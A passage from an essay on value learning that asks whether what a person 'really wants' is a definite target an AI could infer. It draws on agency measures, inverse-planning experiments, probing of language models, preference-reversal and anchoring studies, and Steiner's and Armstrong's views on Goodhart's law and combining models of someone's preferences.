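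None of this would prove that there is a fact about what Ruth really wants. Realists would have the strongest evidence if many systems with different designs and training data represented the same people as having the same goals, and those goals kept giving correct predictions in new circumstances. That would make it less plausible that the goals were just products of somebody's choice of model. Even so, the systems might agree only because they had all learned from people's descriptions of one another.

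### Agents and devices

To decide whether an agent-shaped model is worth having, we need some way to compare it with a model that has no goals in it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into such a comparison. They defined a *device* as something we describe by its response to each input, and an *agent* as something we describe by the goal it pursues. If we start out thinking that the two kinds of explanation are equally likely, then after observing some behaviour

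$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

Here $M_g$ is the average probability of the behaviour under the agent explanations, weighted by how plausible each explanation was beforehand, and $M_d$ is the same average for the device explanations.

Suppose the canteen now puts the curry by the window or by the door at random each day, with the soup in the other place. Ruth goes to the curry on five days running, twice by the window and three times by the door. We consider two agents, one who wants curry and one who wants soup, and each reaches the counter they want 90% of the time. We also consider two devices, one that goes to the window 90% of the time and one that goes to the door 90% of the time. Then

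$$M_g=\tfrac12(0.9^5)+\tfrac12(0.1^5)\approx 0.295,$$

$$M_d=\tfrac12(0.9^2\times 0.1^3)+\tfrac12(0.9^3\times 0.1^2)\approx 0.004,$$

and the probability that Ruth is an agent is about 99%.

But if we add a third device, which walks towards the smell of frying spices 90% of the time, and give all three devices equal weight, $M_d$ rises to about 0.200 and the probability that Ruth is an agent falls to 60%. It will stay at 60% however many more lunches like these we observe, because the smell-follower and the curry-lover make the same predictions. To tell them apart, we would need different circumstances, such as a day when the cook puts lids on the pans.

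Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. Each device's move depended on its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. The agents headed for a balloon but sometimes made mistakes. In the results below, a lower score means a better explanation, and a gap of 2.3 means odds of about ten to one.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
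|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another, if agents can switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| The same path, if agents can't switch goals | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (92%) |

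The method still classified a triangle as an agent when it took nearly twice as many steps as necessary, so perfect rationality isn't required. But the result for the triangle that changed direction depends entirely on whether we allow agents to change their minds. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability that something is an agent is subjective, because it reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

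It also depends on how much computation we leave unpenalised. If every computer program counts as a device, some devices simulate an agent. The agent explanation's advantage can then be no larger than the length of the simulator's description, which is like the limit on how far simplicity could help us interpret Nina's choices. One can weaken this limit by penalising programs that take a long time to run. But the formula doesn't penalise agents for the computation they use in planning, so if we penalise only slow devices, almost anything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest an extra penalty on agents to compensate. It seems that someone has to choose how to balance the two penalties, as Steiner would expect.

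### Measuring how well a goal predicts

A later measure gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a choice between two classes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict someone's choices by assuming a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice between $n$ options, the score for a goal $U$ is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\,E_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(\text{choice})-\log\tfrac1n\right],$$

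where $\pi$ is the actual policy and $\pi_\beta$ is a Boltzmann-rational chooser who has the goal $U$ and pursues it with consistency $\beta$. (MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness".)

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction that assumes it wants cheese has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get the highest possible score, 0.69.

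A mouse that always ran left would score 0 for wanting cheese, because it would reach the cheese only half the time. But it would score the full 0.69 for wanting to be on the left. The measure can detect a habit only when what someone supposedly wants moves around, and even then we can usually think of another goal that fits the habit.

A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one can fix this by making the score negative whenever someone does worse than chance. The fix is sensible, but it rules out the anti-rational reading of Nina by assumption.

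Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One objection is that goals come in many versions. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. Someone who wants to win a tennis match might also want to win it quickly. They also object that these measures usually treat everything except the agent as a passive environment. If two mice are competing for the same cheese and one walks away, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Modeling this requires representing what each mouse thinks about the other, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) also concludes that whether a system has agency, even one as simple as a thermostat, depends on a chosen frame of reference.

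These are good reasons not to treat a score as a discovery about what the mouse really wants, but they matter less when choosing between particular models. Offering the mouse a different piece of cheese will help to show whether it was after the first one. Two observers who compare the same explanations, and agree on how plausible each was beforehand, will draw the same conclusion from the same behaviour.

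### How people read each other's goals

Before researchers looked for goals inside AI systems, psychologists had studied the system that predicts people most often, which is another person. One theory is that we do it by *inverse planning*. We know roughly how somebody would act if they had a certain goal, and we work backwards from their actions:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions})\propto P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal}).$$

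In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested this on 16 people at MIT. Each watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked places. Whenever an animation paused, they rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each place. In a second experiment with 95 animations, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which place the dot had been heading for at an earlier point. Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the predictions of three versions of inverse planning and a simple rule of thumb.

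| Explanation | Correlation with ratings during the path | Correlation with ratings looking back |
|---|---|---|
| The dot has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| The dot may have a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| The dot may change its goal | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| The goal is whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The rule of thumb in the last row involves no planning, but it came close to the best model. The two differed most clearly in animations where the dot went around a wall with a gap in the middle. For a while afterwards, the dot's movements fitted place A and place B equally well. People thought A was nearly twice as likely, presumably because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The rule of thumb used only the last movement, so it rated A and B about equal.

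So people seem to do more than follow the latest cue. But the experiment doesn't show that people see moving dots as agents unprompted, because the experimenters had told them that the dots were intelligent aliens with goals.

Simple cues do worse when the observer has to work out what someone believes as well as what they want. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed people animations of a hungry student choosing between Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks (*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, 2017). In one, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People inferred that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find that truck around the corner, though there was no Mexican truck in the scene.

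Sixteen people rated the student's desires and beliefs in 78 such scenes. The researchers left out five that didn't fit the assumption that the student was rational. Over the remaining 73, their model's inferences correlated with people's ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A rule based on the student's movements did almost as well on beliefs, at 0.77, but reached only 0.62 on desires. A version of the model in which the student already knew where every truck was reached 0.72 on desires and about zero on beliefs. In a second experiment, people couldn't see which food cart was where and had to infer it from somebody's route. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the rule based on movement.

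There is also some evidence that predictions based on goals transfer to new situations. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) describes experiments by Gergely, Csibra and others in which infants between six and twelve months old watched shapes move around obstacles. When the obstacles changed, the infants expected a shape to take the most efficient new path to the same goal. The paper also presents an early inverse planning model that could predict how someone would act after the constraints changed.

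Inverse planning doesn't fully explain how people infer others' intentions. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) found that perfect inverse planning departs from human judgement when there are many ways to reach a goal. Their model matched people better once they added a bias towards predictable plans.

These experiments are good evidence that people use something like an agent-shaped model of one another, at least for simple movements. That helps explain why we find such models natural. But, as with Evans and colleagues' doughnut-shop walks, a model's agreement with people's judgements doesn't show that the judgements are correct. The experiments also don't show that an AI system would need such a model to predict people.

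### Predicting choices and answers

AI systems can now predict human choices across many kinds of experiment. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on records of more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting system, also called Centaur, outperformed existing psychological models at predicting the choices of people who weren't in its training data.

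This is impressive evidence of predictive ability. Binz and colleagues go further and present Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes them as taking the model's replication of human behaviour as a sign that it works like the human mind, and raises several theoretical concerns about Centaur.

Similar behaviour is weak evidence of similar workings, as Dennett's two robot copies of Mary illustrate. Centaur's success is also less informative about desires because psychology experiments often tell people what to aim for, such as winning as many points as possible. A system that reads those instructions can use the stated goal without working out what anybody wants. One could test whether it uses the goal by reversing the instructions, so that people have to win as few points as possible, and checking whether its predictions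 reverse as well.

An assistant for Ruth would need to predict Ruth in particular, which is harder than predicting people in general. Researchers have tried to predict individuals with "digital twins", language models that use data about a person to answer questions as that person would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with the people they imitated on 164 outcomes. Twins with rich data about each person scored 0.748 for accuracy, compared with 0.746 for twins with only demographic information, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Random answers scored 0.629.

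A twin can score high on accuracy while having learned little about the individual. Suppose four colleagues rate the canteen's curry at 3, 4, 4 and 5 out of 5. Twins that answered 4 for everyone would never be wrong by more than one point, but an assistant couldn't use them to find out who likes curry most. Correlation detects this problem better. Across the 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the answers of twins and people was 0.197. The correlation was positive for 157 outcomes and significantly so for 97. The rich data improved the correlation, so the twins had learned something about individuals. But a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people, and the twins' answers varied less than people's did.

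*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* suggests that the twins may rely mostly on demographic stereotypes rather than on a model of how each individual thinks. Twins given a person's data did little better than twins without it, so these results are weak evidence that the twins represented what particular people wanted. Newer language models may make better use of the same data.

### Looking inside language models

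A system can develop internal representations that it was not explicitly trained to form. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model only to predict moves in the board game Othello, and found that the model had developed a representation of the board that affected its predictions. It is therefore reasonable to look for representations of beliefs and desires in models that have learned to predict what people write.

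There is some evidence that language models represent beliefs. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) examined two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, as they processed stories in which a character might not know something that an all-knowing observer would. Simple probes of the models' activity could often detect whether a statement was true according to the character and according to the observer. Accuracy varied with the task and the model, and was generally higher for the observer's beliefs. More complex probes did better, which suggests that some of the information was present in a form that was harder for simple probes to read. Altering these representations also changed how well the models answered questions about what characters believed.

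This goes beyond reading, but a change in the number of correct answers doesn't quite meet the altering grade, because an alteration that simply confused the model would also change its score. It would be more convincing if one alteration made the model predict that the character would look in the cupboard, and the opposite alteration made it predict that she would look in the fridge. The experiment also concerned beliefs, and an agent-shaped model must represent desires as well. Still, representing false beliefs is a large part of treating somebody as an agent. Without it, a system can't tell that the food-truck student went around the corner hoping for Mexican food.

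Researchers have also looked for goals, but mostly the AI system's own. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which varied in size and number of walls. It made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids, but its performance did not differ significantly when they rotated or reflected the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. This is a modest form of transfer, since the layout changed while the task stayed the same.

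Other changes did mislead the model. When the grid contained a locked door and a key, it collected the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, it picked up the key in 17% of runs. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It may just have been following a cue that is usually helpful, as Ruth might when she joins a queue because other people are in it. But someone who saw only these runs might conclude that the model wanted keys.

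Arghal and colleagues then used probes to read a rough map from the model's internal activity. The map included the model's own position and the goal's location, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Before the model reasoned, its activity contained more information about the layout and later moves. Afterwards, more of the information was about the next move. However, the researchers had given the model a text version of the whole grid with the goal marked on it, so finding the goal's location in its activity is weaker evidence than finding a goal it had to infer.

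Similar methods could test whether a model represents somebody else's goal. Researchers could show it the path of a walker whose destination isn't marked, ask it to predict the next steps, and probe its internal representations for the destination. They could then change that representation to a different destination, move the walls, and see whether the model predicted an efficient route there. They could compare the results with the human judgements collected using Baker and colleagues' mazes.

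### Saying "I want curry" and wanting it

Even if researchers found a part of a language model that seemed to represent Ruth's desire for curry, it might represent only that she would *say* she wants curry. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people state their desires, and representing what people are likely to say about their desires would help predict that text. People usually want what they say they want, so either representation would help to predict Ruth's lunch.

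What people say they want can differ from what they actually want when they have a reason to misreport it. Suppose Ruth tells her boss she loves the curry he makes on Fridays, but she takes the soup whenever he is away. A model that represented only what she would say could predict her compliments. To predict her lunches as well, it would also have to learn what leads her to choose the soup, which could be a habit rather than a desire.

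Researchers could look for separate representations of what Ruth says and what she wants. Changing the first should change what the model predicts she will tell her boss, but not what it predicts she will eat when he is away. If they change the second, the model should predict different private lunches and attempts to get a different dish, but the same compliments. The researchers could then move the counters to check that the second representation doesn't just encode a habit of walking to a certain place.

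None of the studies described above makes this distinction. The digital twin studies compare twins' responses with people's, so a twin could do well by predicting what someone would say. Centaur predicts choices in experiments, which is closer to what is needed, but the instructions may supply the goal. The work on beliefs doesn't compare what characters say they want with what they want. The animated figures in the inverse planning experiments didn't speak, so observers couldn't rely on what the figures said, but the figures had no desires of their own to compare with the observers' judgements.

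If the experiment succeeded, it would be good evidence that the model attributes wants to Ruth and doesn't merely repeat the way people talk about wants. Ruth would probably thank an assistant that relied on the representation of what she would say, but it would keep ordering her the boss's curry every Friday instead of what she wants.

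## Is "what a person really wants" a single target?

Even if an assistant could distinguish what Ruth wants from what she says she wants, it would have a single target only if her choices all came from one set of wants. Psychologists and economists have tested this by asking people about the same options in different ways. The answers often don't fit any single ranking of the options.

### Two answers about the same bets

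Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets that paid about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning \$4 and a 1% chance of losing \$1, while the riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning \$16 and a 67% chance of losing \$2. People first said which bet they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. Someone with one set of wants should put the higher price on the bet they chose.

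| Experiment | Those who chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher | Those who chose the riskier bet but priced the safer one higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% of such choices | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real bets, selling prices | 56% | 11% |

The buying prices are weaker evidence than the selling prices. Paying for a bet changes how much money you end up with, so a consistent person could sometimes reverse for that reason, but this can't explain reversals with selling prices.

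Carelessness doesn't explain the results either. Suppose each person has a true preference that is the same in both tasks, but sometimes misreports it. Let $p$ be the probability that someone truly prefers the safer bet. To fit the answers from any of the three experiments, $p(1-p)$ would have to be at least 0.27, but its highest possible value is 0.25, when $p$ is one half. In the experiment with real bets, the experimenter reminded students of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider before the final round. Eleven of the 14 still reversed at least once.

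Lichtenstein and Slovic questioned one student who had three times chosen a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points (otherwise losing 100) over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 (otherwise losing 150). His final prices were 400 points for the safer bet and 550 for the riskier one. Someone could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer one, which he prefers, and then buy the safer one from him for 400. He would have no bet and 150 fewer points, and the same trades could be repeated.

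People probably use different methods for the two tasks. When they price a bet, they start with the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the chance of losing. When they choose, they can compare the two bets feature by feature. One student said he was using "two different models" and wouldn't change his answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that we should be suspicious of attempts to infer people's utilities from either bids or choices. An assistant that learned from Ruth's choices and another that learned from her prices could both predict her well but infer different preferences.

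The reversals don't show that people have no definite wants. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately picked bets of nearly equal average value, so a reversal usually cost little, and the students all seem to have been sure they wanted to win. But the students weren't simply indifferent between the bets. In the largest experiment, they rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, and just as high when they reversed. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, even for bets that lost money on average.

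### Prices from a social security number

Other experiments suggest that even when the method of asking stays the same, people's answers can depend on something irrelevant. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students said whether they would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth were willing to pay an average of \$56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth were willing to pay \$16.

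Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a trackball, so they seemed to know which they wanted more but not how much they wanted either.

In another experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant high-pitched tone for 30 seconds. Ariely and colleagues asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Then everyone named the payment they would want for hearing the tone for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, over nine rounds. People who had first been asked about 10 cents wanted about 40 cents on average, and those who had been asked about 50 cents wanted about 60. The gap didn't shrink as they gained experience with the tone. Both groups asked for more to listen for longer, and the ratios between their prices for different durations were much the same.

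This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find a person's real wants by looking for consistency. Ariely and colleagues think that people often settle on a first price for poor reasons and then keep their later prices consistent with it. If so, an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm could fit a tidy reward function to either group, and we couldn't infer from the fit whether the first price reflected a stable want.

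But perhaps only the conversion into money is arbitrary. In a version with higher stakes, 90 students set prices for hearing the tone after seeing a sum made from three digits of their social security number. Those with numbers below the median asked for \$3.55 on average, and those above it for \$5.76. They also ranked the tone against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and the number had no detectable effect on the ranking. An assistant could perhaps learn that Ruth finds missing a bus worse than the tone, even if she has no fixed dollar value for either. However, Ariely and colleagues report in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after trying a sample, which would be harder to attribute to the conversion into money.

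The price experiments also haven't replicated well. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, had students generate a random number and then set selling prices for six goods. Among the 79 students they analysed, the correlation between number and price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 and was significant for only one good. In the original study, it had ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. In a second experiment, which used buying prices as the original had, they found correlations close to zero among 78 students. They found no effect for lotteries. They acknowledge that moving the experiment from a classroom to a laboratory and changing some of the goods may explain the difference from the original results.

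Researchers even disagree about what counts as a failed replication. Maniadis, Tufano and List, in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, used new evidence on anchoring to argue for caution about first findings in general. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones. Later studies suggest that irrelevant numbers moderately affect prices, but less than early studies indicated, so it would be unwise to rely much on the \$56 keyboard. The preference reversals are better evidence against a single ranking because they don't depend on an effect of that size.

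### The rational agent inside

One response is that people do have a single set of wants, but mistakes keep them from choosing accordingly. Economists who take this view try to work out what someone would have chosen without the mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell explains all the errors, but nobody explains how the agent inside comes to have coherent preferences.

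In one experiment, some students received a coffee mug and said at what prices they would sell it back. Their median price was \$7.12. Other students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation was \$3.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so it seems irrational for the valuations to differ so much. But we can't tell from this whether \$7.12 is too high or \$3.12 is too low.

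Hunger can have a similar effect. In a workplace study, people chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. One could say that hunger distorted their judgement of unhealthy snacks, or that being full made them forget how good those snacks are.

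Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If two energy suppliers sell exactly the same product and someone picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, we can safely say they wanted to pay less. We can rank these options by price, without asking how the customer sees them, but we have no such ranking for apples and Mars bars.

Their criticism applies directly to much of value learning. When Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a planner and a reward function, the reward function corresponds to the inner agent and the planner's biases to the shell. In Evans and colleagues' model, the walker's preference is similarly whatever they would choose if they didn't discount the future. These models can still be useful, but fitting one to somebody's behaviour doesn't show that the person has an inner agent.

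*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. If purified preferences only have to be structurally rational, we can start from the preferences a person has and ask what they would be if they were coherent, without imagining a perfect reasoner hidden inside the person.

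This seems a good answer to the charge of bad psychology, but it still leaves more than one possible target. A student would be coherent if they valued the mug at \$7.12, \$5 or \$3.12, as long as the value was the same whether they were selling or choosing. The same problem arises in a well-known puzzle about gambling. Many people prefer a certain \$500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of \$2.5 million, an 89% chance of \$500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 10% chance of \$2.5 million to an 11% chance of \$500,000. Holding both preferences violates expected utility theory, but someone could become consistent by giving up either one.

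Not everyone who favours purification holds the view that Infante and colleagues criticise. In *On the Econ within*, they acknowledge that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of their main targets, doesn't fully endorse it. Giving up on purification also leaves a practical problem. Thoma (2020) asks how economists can measure welfare without simply overruling people whose choices don't fit one ranking. An assistant that has to order someone's snack a week ahead has the same problem.

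### Where reflection ends

Perhaps people would settle on one set of wants if they thought harder. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried something like this in interviews with 11 of the students who had bet for real. The interviewer first pointed out the inconsistency. If that didn't work, the interviewer called it irrational, and then explained how someone could exploit it to drain the student's points. Six students changed their answers after a little persuasion, three changed them only after hearing how they could lose their points, and two refused, insisting that their original answers showed how they really felt.

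So how far these students revised their preferences depended on how hard someone pressed them. They could also have become consistent in more than one way. The student who lost 150 points could have stopped the losses by lowering his price for the riskier bet, raising his price for the safer one, or deciding that he would rather play the riskier bet after all.

People may diverge much more when they reflect on situations far from ordinary life. Steiner's *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* gives the example of health. With today's medicine, someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants their organs to keep working as they do now will choose much the same treatments. If doctors could offer an artificial body, the first person might welcome it and the second might refuse. A single person could also extend their own wish for health in either direction, and their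 past behavior may not settle which.

Steiner borrows an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compared moral theories to San Francisco Bay Area train lines that share a track for several stops and then split. On the shared track, it doesn't matter which train you are on. Steiner thinks that once the lines split, asking which train you really wanted doesn't help.

Realists could aim only for the cases where different accounts of what a person wants agree. Coherent extrapolated volition works this way, since it acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. This would give an AI an incomplete target, which would offer the least guidance in the strange situations that a powerful AI might create.

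Another possibility is that a person has many wants, all real, that sometimes conflict. A reader of Steiner's posts suggested this, citing the trolley problem, where you can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. The reader finds both a preference for saving lives and a preference against killing. Steiner accepted this way of talking but warned against picturing a few dozen little agents bargaining inside the head. He imagines something more like ten thousand overlapping models of a person, most of them as passive as different descriptions of a thermostat. He doesn't settle his own conflict about the trolley through a compromise, such as pushing the lever one way for a while and then the other.

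The reader's description shows that the experiments prove little against realism as such. It could be a fact that the student wanted a safe win and also wanted a large one, with no further fact about how the two desires combine. There would then be truths about what he wanted, but they would not form a single target.

### Goodhart's law between models

Steiner's "Relative Goodhart" compares one model of what a person wants with other reasonable models, especially the ones that seem obvious when we talk it through. Pursuing one model too hard risks creating situations that are bad according to the others.

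Steiner likes dancing and the taste of sugar. One natural model of him deals with large parts of his day, such as going dancing or taking the bus. Another deals with brief sensations, such as tasting something sweet or stretching his back. An ordinary evening with dessert and dancing is good according to both models. But an AI that optimized only for the second might keep him at home eating sugar forever. We can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing his true values, because this outcome is good according to the second model and very bad according to the first.

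Goodhart's law still applies. If an AI searches through millions of options for the one that a particular model scores highest, it will tend to find options that score well because of that model's quirks. These options will also tend to be extreme, so nobody will have checked whether the models give them similar scores.

Steiner sees this as progress because developers can compare an AI's model with other models, but not with true values, which they don't have. This is an advantage, but it provides limited security because all the models could be wrong in the same way. For example, ten models based on what the smoker of 1900 said and did could all imply that smoking suited that person. Steiner could add an eleventh model of what the smoker would want after learning the risks, but somebody has to decide that this model belongs in the group.

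A commenter on the posts also questioned whether doing without true values makes the problem easier. Arguments from Goodhart's law are meant to show that something will go wrong, and they are stronger if they start from favourable assumptions. If using a measure is dangerous even when there are true values to aim at, it may be more dangerous when there are none.

### Preferences about being modelled

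When the models conflict, we need a way to choose between them. Steiner uses meta-preferences for this, and he also counts as meta-preferences our views about which of our own desires we endorse and how to weigh one desire against another. For example, most people firmly believe that nobody should trade all their dancing for sugar, even if they have never put this into words.

Meta-preferences let Steiner criticise an AI even if it never contradicts a clear preference. Suppose an AI faces many moral questions on which human intuitions are almost evenly balanced, and settles each one by picking the answer that leads to more paperclips. No single decision looks wrong, but the method is plainly bad because nobody wants close moral questions to be decided by which answer produces more paperclips.

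Meta-preferences can be as narrow and contradictory as other preferences, and an AI would likewise have to infer them from what people say and do. They are also hard to act on. Steiner points out that a language model can easily state how someone wants to be modeled, but making that statement change how the system models the person is much harder.

A meta-preference that matters especially to Steiner is that an AI should be cautious about pushing the world outside the domain of validity of our preferences. The simplest way to define such a domain is to attach a warning to a model, as physicists do when they say not to use Newton's mechanics near the speed of light. Steiner's other definition uses a large collection of models. We can trust the models where they broadly agree about what someone wants, and we should trust them less as they disagree more.

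The models must agree about what the person *wants*, not only about what they will do, so the choice of models is very important. The rational and anti-rational models of Nina predict the same choice at every meal but imply opposite things about which dish she wants. If the collection includes both, its models agree almost nowhere, and the domain of validity nearly disappears. We therefore can't use Steiner's caution in place of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed we need, because we must first use some of those assumptions to rule out the absurd models.

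### A meal that one model loves

Steiner illustrates the temptation to leave the domain with a search for the perfect meal. Suppose an assistant has ten models of what Ruth likes to eat, each scoring meals out of 10. Nine of them give a certain strange meal a score of 2, but the tenth gives it 1,000. The assistant could instead serve an ordinary meal that all ten models score at 7. The average score for the strange meal is

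$$\frac{9\times 2+1{,}000}{10}=101.8,$$

so an assistant that goes by the average will serve it. One that goes by the median or the minimum will serve the ordinary meal, since the strange meal scores 2 on both.

| Meal | Scores from the ten models | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | all 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Strange | nine 2s and a 1,000 | 101.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Promising | nine 9s and a 5 | 8.6 | 9 | 5 |
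| Dangerous | nine 9s and a −1,000 | −91.9 | 9 | −1,000 |

The last two meals, which are not in Steiner's example, show that the cautious rules also have faults. Under the minimum, one model's low score can rule out a meal that the other nine rate as an improvement. The median ignores the score from the only model that accounts for Ruth's nut allergy. Steiner suggests giving more weight to pessimistic models than to optimistic ones, which would give a result between the mean and the minimum.

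Averaging makes sense if exactly one model is right and we don't know which. Serving the strange meal then has a nine in ten chance of producing a poor lunch and a one in ten chance of producing one scoring 1,000. If the scores already measure how much each lunch matters, the standard advice is to maximise the average. We should also look for evidence about which model is right.

Steiner thinks this advice doesn't apply if no model is uniquely right. There is then no lottery, because no hidden fact about Ruth could make the 1,000 correct. Reasonable ways of understanding her just no longer agree about the meal. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, he says there is no "indescribable heavenworld" in the strange situations where models of our preferences disagree, and that it would no longer make much sense there to say we preferred anything.

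He goes so far as to say that his kind of caution makes no sense for someone who believes in one true model. That seems too strong. A realist doesn't have to give each model an equal chance of being right. A score of 1,000 out of 10 is good evidence that a model has broken down, and the strange meal has a higher expected score than the ordinary one only if the tenth model's probability is above about 0.5%:

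$$1{,}000p+2(1-p)>7\quad\text{when}\quad p>\frac{5}{998}\approx 0.005.$$

A realist would serve the ordinary meal if they thought the tenth model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. They would also serve it if they instead believed no lunch could be worth more than 10, because capping the top score at 10 lowers the strange meal's average to 2.8.

Realists can also be averse to risk, though a little aversion isn't enough to make them reject the strange meal. If we average the square roots of the scores, so that each extra point counts for less than the one before, the strange meal still wins by 4.4 to 2.6. If we average the logarithms, it loses by 1.3 to 1.9. Even if the original scores were supposed to include any aversion to risk already, a realist can reject the rule of maximising the average, as some philosophers do, and still believe that one model is true.

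Steiner's view doesn't automatically lead to caution either. Without a true model, an assistant doesn't have to side with the pessimists. Ruth might like an assistant that occasionally risks her lunch on a wild suggestion. Steiner would presumably allow this, since he treats caution as a preference that people happen to have about how an AI should treat them.

The two views differ more over what to do about the disagreement. A realist has reason to keep investigating until nine models turn out to be wrong. Steiner may also want Ruth to try a spoonful, but he doesn't assume that more evidence will always rule out all but one model. And if the meal is more like heroin than curry, trying it may change what she wants, so her enthusiasm afterwards is weak evidence of whether the tenth model was right before.

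### Armstrong's attempt to build a single target

Stuart Armstrong agrees with Steiner that the facts about people leave their preferences partly undefined, but he has proposed constructing one set of preferences anyway. *Some Comments* describes the plan as starting from "partial preferences", which are simple comparisons such as "A is better than B", each tied to how the person pictured the situation when making it. The system sorts these into levels, with preferences about things at the bottom, preferences about preferences above them, and so on. It then combines them from the top down, revising its method after each level, until it has a utility function that scores entire histories of the world.

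Suppose Nina has to choose a snack for next week. After lunch she prefers an apple, and in the late afternoon she prefers a Mars bar. She also says that she chooses better when she isn't hungry. The system first uses this statement to set the weights, giving her judgements after lunch, say, three times the weight of her hungry ones. The apple then wins by 3 to 1. If Nina had said instead that she didn't want her sensible moods to rule out everything she enjoyed, the same snack preferences might have led to the Mars bar.

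The plan would give an AI a single target without claiming that the target already existed. A commenter on *Goodhart: Endgame* said that Armstrong wants a utility function because a system that maximises one is stable when it reflects on itself, whereas other systems may not be. The student who could lose 150 points at a time shows why this is appealing. But many utility functions would have protected him, and stability doesn't help us choose among them.

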